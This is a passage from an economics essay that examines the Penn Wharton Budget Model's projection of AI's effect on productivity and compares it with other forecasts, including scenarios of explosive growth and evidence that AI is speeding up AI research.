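| 2029 | 0.15 | Filled in | 0.42% |
| 2030 | 0.18 | PWBM | 0.60% |
| 2031 | 0.19 | Filled in | 0.79% |
| 2032 | 0.20 | PWBM | 0.99% |
| 2033 | 0.19 | Filled in | 1.18% |
| 2034 | 0.17 | Filled in | 1.35% |
| 2035 | 0.16 | Filled in | 1.51% |

PWBM's yearly figures add up to its published cumulative gain of 1.5%. About 60% of that gain comes after 2030.

The path also implies a rough adoption rate. If the affected share had risen to 12% by 2035, about halfway to 15%, and savings had reached 30%, full adoption would raise TFP by 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.535 = 1.9%. A gain of 1.5% would then require an adoption rate of nearly 80%. So in ten years, firms would have to go from using AI on very little of the work that suits it to using it on most of that work.

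### AI's effect on productivity so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's contribution to aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no link across the economy but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

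A small effect on productivity in the first years fits PWBM's projection and lower forecasts equally well, so it can't be used to tell which is right. PWBM projects that AI will have added only about 0.06% to productivity by the end of 2026. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66% over ten years, spread evenly, would add about 0.13% in two years. PWBM's gain is larger in the long run but starts more slowly.

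Contributions of this size are also very hard to detect. The business news program Marketplace (2025) reported that US labor productivity grew by 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% since the early 2000s. That difference is at least six times AI's projected contribution in its peak year. If, for illustration, productivity growth typically varied by one percentage point from year to year around a known trend, a constant boost of 0.2 percentage points would take 100 years to detect at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

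Comparing industries gives a better chance of finding an effect, because AI should help the most exposed industries first. Soto and colleagues found that labor productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, than in less exposed ones. But each group's trend has stayed fairly consistent over time, so they see little sign so far that gains on individual tasks are raising productivity across whole industries.

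The information sector may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity there growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but it isn't enough to separate AI's effect from that of other changes in the industry, which also includes many of the companies selling AI.

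The task is harder because official statistics have no separate entry for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, which uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, found that AI raised productivity in its main model, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians may credit some of AI's gains to investment in equipment instead of TFP. If a law firm uses AI to do the same work and cuts its fees, its revenue falls, and measured output may fall too unless the price data fully capture the cut.

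## Why the growth boost fades and what the model leaves out

In PWBM's projection, AI's yearly contribution to growth peaks in 2032 and then falls, even though firms keep using AI and AI keeps improving. The formula multiplies the TFP gain at full adoption by the adoption rate, so AI adds to growth only while at least one of them is rising.

Suppose full adoption would raise TFP by 1.6% one year and 1.7% the next, while adoption rises from 50% to 58%. The actual gain rises from 1.6% × 0.50 = 0.80% to 1.7% × 0.58 = 0.99%, so AI adds 0.19 percentage points to growth. Twenty years later, the gain from full adoption might have levelled off at 3%, while adoption rises from 95% to 95.5%. AI then adds only 0.015 percentage points to growth, although the economy is almost 3% larger because of it.

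Improvements in AI delay this decline but don't prevent it, because Arnon projects that labor cost savings won't rise above 40% and the affected share of GDP won't rise above about 15%.

Whether a technology's effect on growth has to fade depends on what kind of technology it is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish three kinds:

- The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, but once every workplace had one, it added nothing more to growth.
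- The electric dynamo replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to a factory's machines. Factory owners could then rearrange their buildings, which raised productivity again. A series of such follow-on innovations can keep growth high for much longer.
- The microscope made research itself more efficient, so it sped up the arrival of new ideas.

PWBM's formula treats AI like the light bulb, a technology that stops adding to growth once it is widely adopted, except that AI keeps improving for a few decades. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI also resembles the dynamo, which led to further innovations, and the microscope, which improved research itself, though they say it is too early to know whether it will raise productivity growth across the economy. They also point out that the historical growth trend already includes the boost from earlier information technology,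 which is fading. Generative AI could therefore add as much as PWBM projects and still only replace the growth that earlier technologies used to contribute.

### The lasting 0.04 percentage points

Part of the growth boost PWBM projects does not fade. Arnon expects the sectors most exposed to AI to gain a larger share of the economy as AI makes them more productive. TFP already grows faster in those sectors than elsewhere, so the shift raises the economy's average growth rate.

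For example, suppose exposed sectors produce 40% of GDP and their TFP grows by 1.6% a year, while TFP in the other sectors grows by 0.6%. Average TFP growth is 0.40 × 1.6% + 0.60 × 0.6% = 1.00%. If the exposed sectors' share of GDP rises to 44%, the average becomes 0.44 × 1.6% + 0.56 × 0.6% = 1.04%.

Without this shift, PWBM's projected gain would level off at around 3% after 2055, because almost nothing else adds to it by then.

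Soto and colleagues found that productivity grows faster in exposed sectors, but Eloundou and colleagues found little relationship between exposure and productivity growth.

Whether exposed sectors will gain share is also uncertain. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, and its share of GDP rises only if customers buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. If AI halves the price of tax advice, spending on it rises only if people buy more than twice as much. If they buy only a little more, spending on it falls, and a larger share of GDP goes to things like haircuts and construction, where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

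The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) includes scenarios with a Baumol effect, in which sectors that gain little from AI, such as construction and personal services, grow as a share of GDP. OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief also allow for the effect in their projections for 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The table below shows how much depends on demand. It assumes that exposed sectors start at 40% of GDP, that their TFP grows 1pp a year faster, and that AI lowers their prices by 7.5% relative to other prices, equivalent to a gain of about 3% for the whole economy. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper.

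| Elasticity of substitution | Exposed sectors' new share of GDP | Lasting effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.1% | −0.01pp |
| 1 | 40.0% | None |
| 2 | 41.9% | +0.02pp |
| 3 | 43.8% | +0.04pp |

Under these assumptions, PWBM's figure requires an elasticity of about 3, which seems high for such broad sectors. If exposed sectors grew 2 percentage points faster instead of 1, an elasticity of 2 would be enough. Arnon publishes neither number. Exposed sectors may also gain share for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising incomes, but those gains can't count as part of AI's effect.

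### The omissions PWBM lists

Arnon names three things that the projection leaves out: changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and effects on innovation.

Accounting for changes in quality could raise or lower the estimate. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT improved the writing as well as saving time, but a formula based on labor costs counts only the time saved. If a company's AI assistant closed support requests faster but gave more wrong answers, the formula would count the labor savings but miss the decline in service.

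New products could matter much more. Baily and colleagues note that the computer led to cash machines, office software and the equipment that directs internet traffic. PWBM's formula, applied to the computer in the 1960s, could have included the savings on existing clerical work but none of these products.

The effect on innovation is the hardest to estimate because it builds on itself over time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes a simple version of this effect. In the model, society spends a given share of GDP on research, so when AI raises GDP, research spending rises too. A 5% rise in GDP initially raises TFP growth from 1.00% to about 1.05% a year. The increase then shrinks because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

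Korinek and colleagues' numbers imply only a modest addition to PWBM's projection. Over several decades, a 3% gain in GDP would raise the stock of ideas by about 0.35 × 3% ≈ 1%, and TFP by about 0.6%. But they consider their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, partly because research in their model doesn't lead to better AI.

### Investment

PWBM also leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity encourages, although Arnon doesn't list this omission among the limitations. Acemoglu adds an investment response to his TFP estimate.

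The investment response can be large. In the mildest scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI raises TFP by 0.7% and the capital stock by 2.3% by the start of 2030. Capital earns 40% of income, so GDP rises by about 0.7% + 0.4 × 2.3% = 1.6%, more than twice the TFP gain. Investment rises this much partly because half of the AI use in this scenario moves work from people to computers, which firms have to buy or rent. If the ratio of GDP growth to TFP growth were the same in PWBM's projection, the 1.5% TFP gain in 2035 would come with a GDP gain of more than 3%.

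*How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, puts the GDP gain in 2035 at about 1.9%. According to an endnote, the memo applies rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that makes budget projections for Congress, to PWBM's yearly TFP gains, so this is not an independent forecast. The rules presumably allow for some extra investment, which would explain why the result is higher than PWBM's 1.5%.

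The memo's estimate that AI would reduce federal debt by $435 billion by 2035 comes from the same calculation. It is close to PWBM's own estimate of $400 billion, but both start from the same TFP path, so their agreement is little evidence that the path is right.

### Why explosive growth can't appear

Some economists and AI researchers think AI could cause explosive growth, which usually means the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. PWBM's method couldn't produce this result even with extreme inputs.

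If AI did all of the exposed work in PWBM's baseline for free, the profitable share, the savings and the adoption rate would all be 100%. With Acemoglu's labor share of 53.5%, TFP would then rise by 0.40 × 0.535 = 21%. If that happened over ten years, it would add about 2pp a year to growth. The boost would then end, because the list of tasks is fixed and the savings on a task can't exceed its cost.

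A calculation this extreme also stretches the formula too far, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes.

The formula also has no feedback from economic output to AI's capabilities. In most models of explosive growth, AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the resulting improvements in AI raise output again. In PWBM's projection, Arnon sets the path of AI's capabilities in advance, and it doesn't change with the economy.

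### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

Korinek and colleagues show that very fast growth is possible for a time even without much feedback. They describe three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. The table gives each scenario's main assumptions, with productivity gains converted into cost reductions, and its results at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
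|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
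| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the difference between the extreme scenario and PWBM's projection comes from the inputs. With the extreme scenario's values and labor's 60% share of income, PWBM's formula would give a TFP gain of 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 9.9%. PWBM's path gives only about 0.4% by the end of 2029. Investment accounts for much of the remaining gap between the two GDP forecasts, because more of the extreme scenario's GDP gain comes from extra capital than from TFP.

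Faster innovation plays almost no part. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues explain that research still depends on physical tasks, and that extra research takes decades to have its full effect.

The 15.4% growth rate is also temporary. It comes from a year when AI's reach and adoption are both rising steeply, and both have upper limits in this model, as they do in PWBM's. The paper stops at 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots.

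Korinek and colleagues say that PWBM's projection is comparable to their "substantial" scenario, but it is lower than even their "modest" one. They may have compared PWBM's total gain of 1.5% by 2035 with other forecasts of gains of 1.5 percentage points every year.

### Growth with feedback

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from a research organization that studies trends in AI, does include the feedback. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together increase the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

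In GATE, AI also adds to the workforce through "digital workers" that take over whole tasks and whose number can grow as fast as the supply of computing power. In PWBM's projection, AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 25% to 40%, and the number of people who can do everything else still limits the size of the economy.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the Baumol effect to hold growth back more, since the tasks AI can't yet do should become bottlenecks. The default settings already make tasks hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6.

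They then added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any task, given enough computing power and innovation, and that software can replace human labor completely without robots or other equipment. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also assumes that all investment decisions are made by a planner who knows what will benefit households in the long run.

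Some of GATE's predictions are clearly wrong. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, while the largest plan Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, is for $500 billion. They also consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE is more useful for showing how feedback can speed up growth than for estimating how fast the economy will grow.

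### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The best direct evidence on this feedback is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the AI company's internal data. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

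One analysis estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It concluded with confidence that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

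The finding undermines PWBM's assumption that AI's progress doesn't depend on AI. It is weaker evidence of how much larger the economy will become. Faster progress would make savings reach 40% sooner, but it would raise PWBM's long-run estimate only if savings went beyond 40% or AI became useful for more work. Firms outside the AI industry would still need time to adopt the better models.

### Whether the omissions change the conclusion

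The disagreement over PWBM's projection is therefore partly about what a forecast should include. If Baily and colleagues are right, generative AI's longest-lasting effects will come from follow-on inventions and faster research, which PWBM largely leaves out. Potlogea and Ho go further, saying they find it hard to understand economists who are confident that AI won't greatly accelerate growth, though they also reject the view that explosive growth is nearly certain.

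Smetters takes the opposite view. He told Wharton's podcast that AI is "not that transformative" and, citing Arnon, compared its effect to email's effect on communication, according to Knowledge at Wharton. He was also warning against policymakers' belief that AI will remove the need to control the federal budget, and a cautious estimate makes sense for that purpose.

Some other economists, surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave more specific reasons to expect limits, including shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, and the time businesses need to integrate new tools. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has never happened.

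These are good reasons to doubt growth of 15% or 20% a year, but they don't show that PWBM's much smaller figure is right. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports survey results for academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expects annual US growth of 2.5%, while government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0% for the medium term. The difference of half a percentage point is more than twice what PWBM expects AI to add in its peak year, though AI may not account for all of it.
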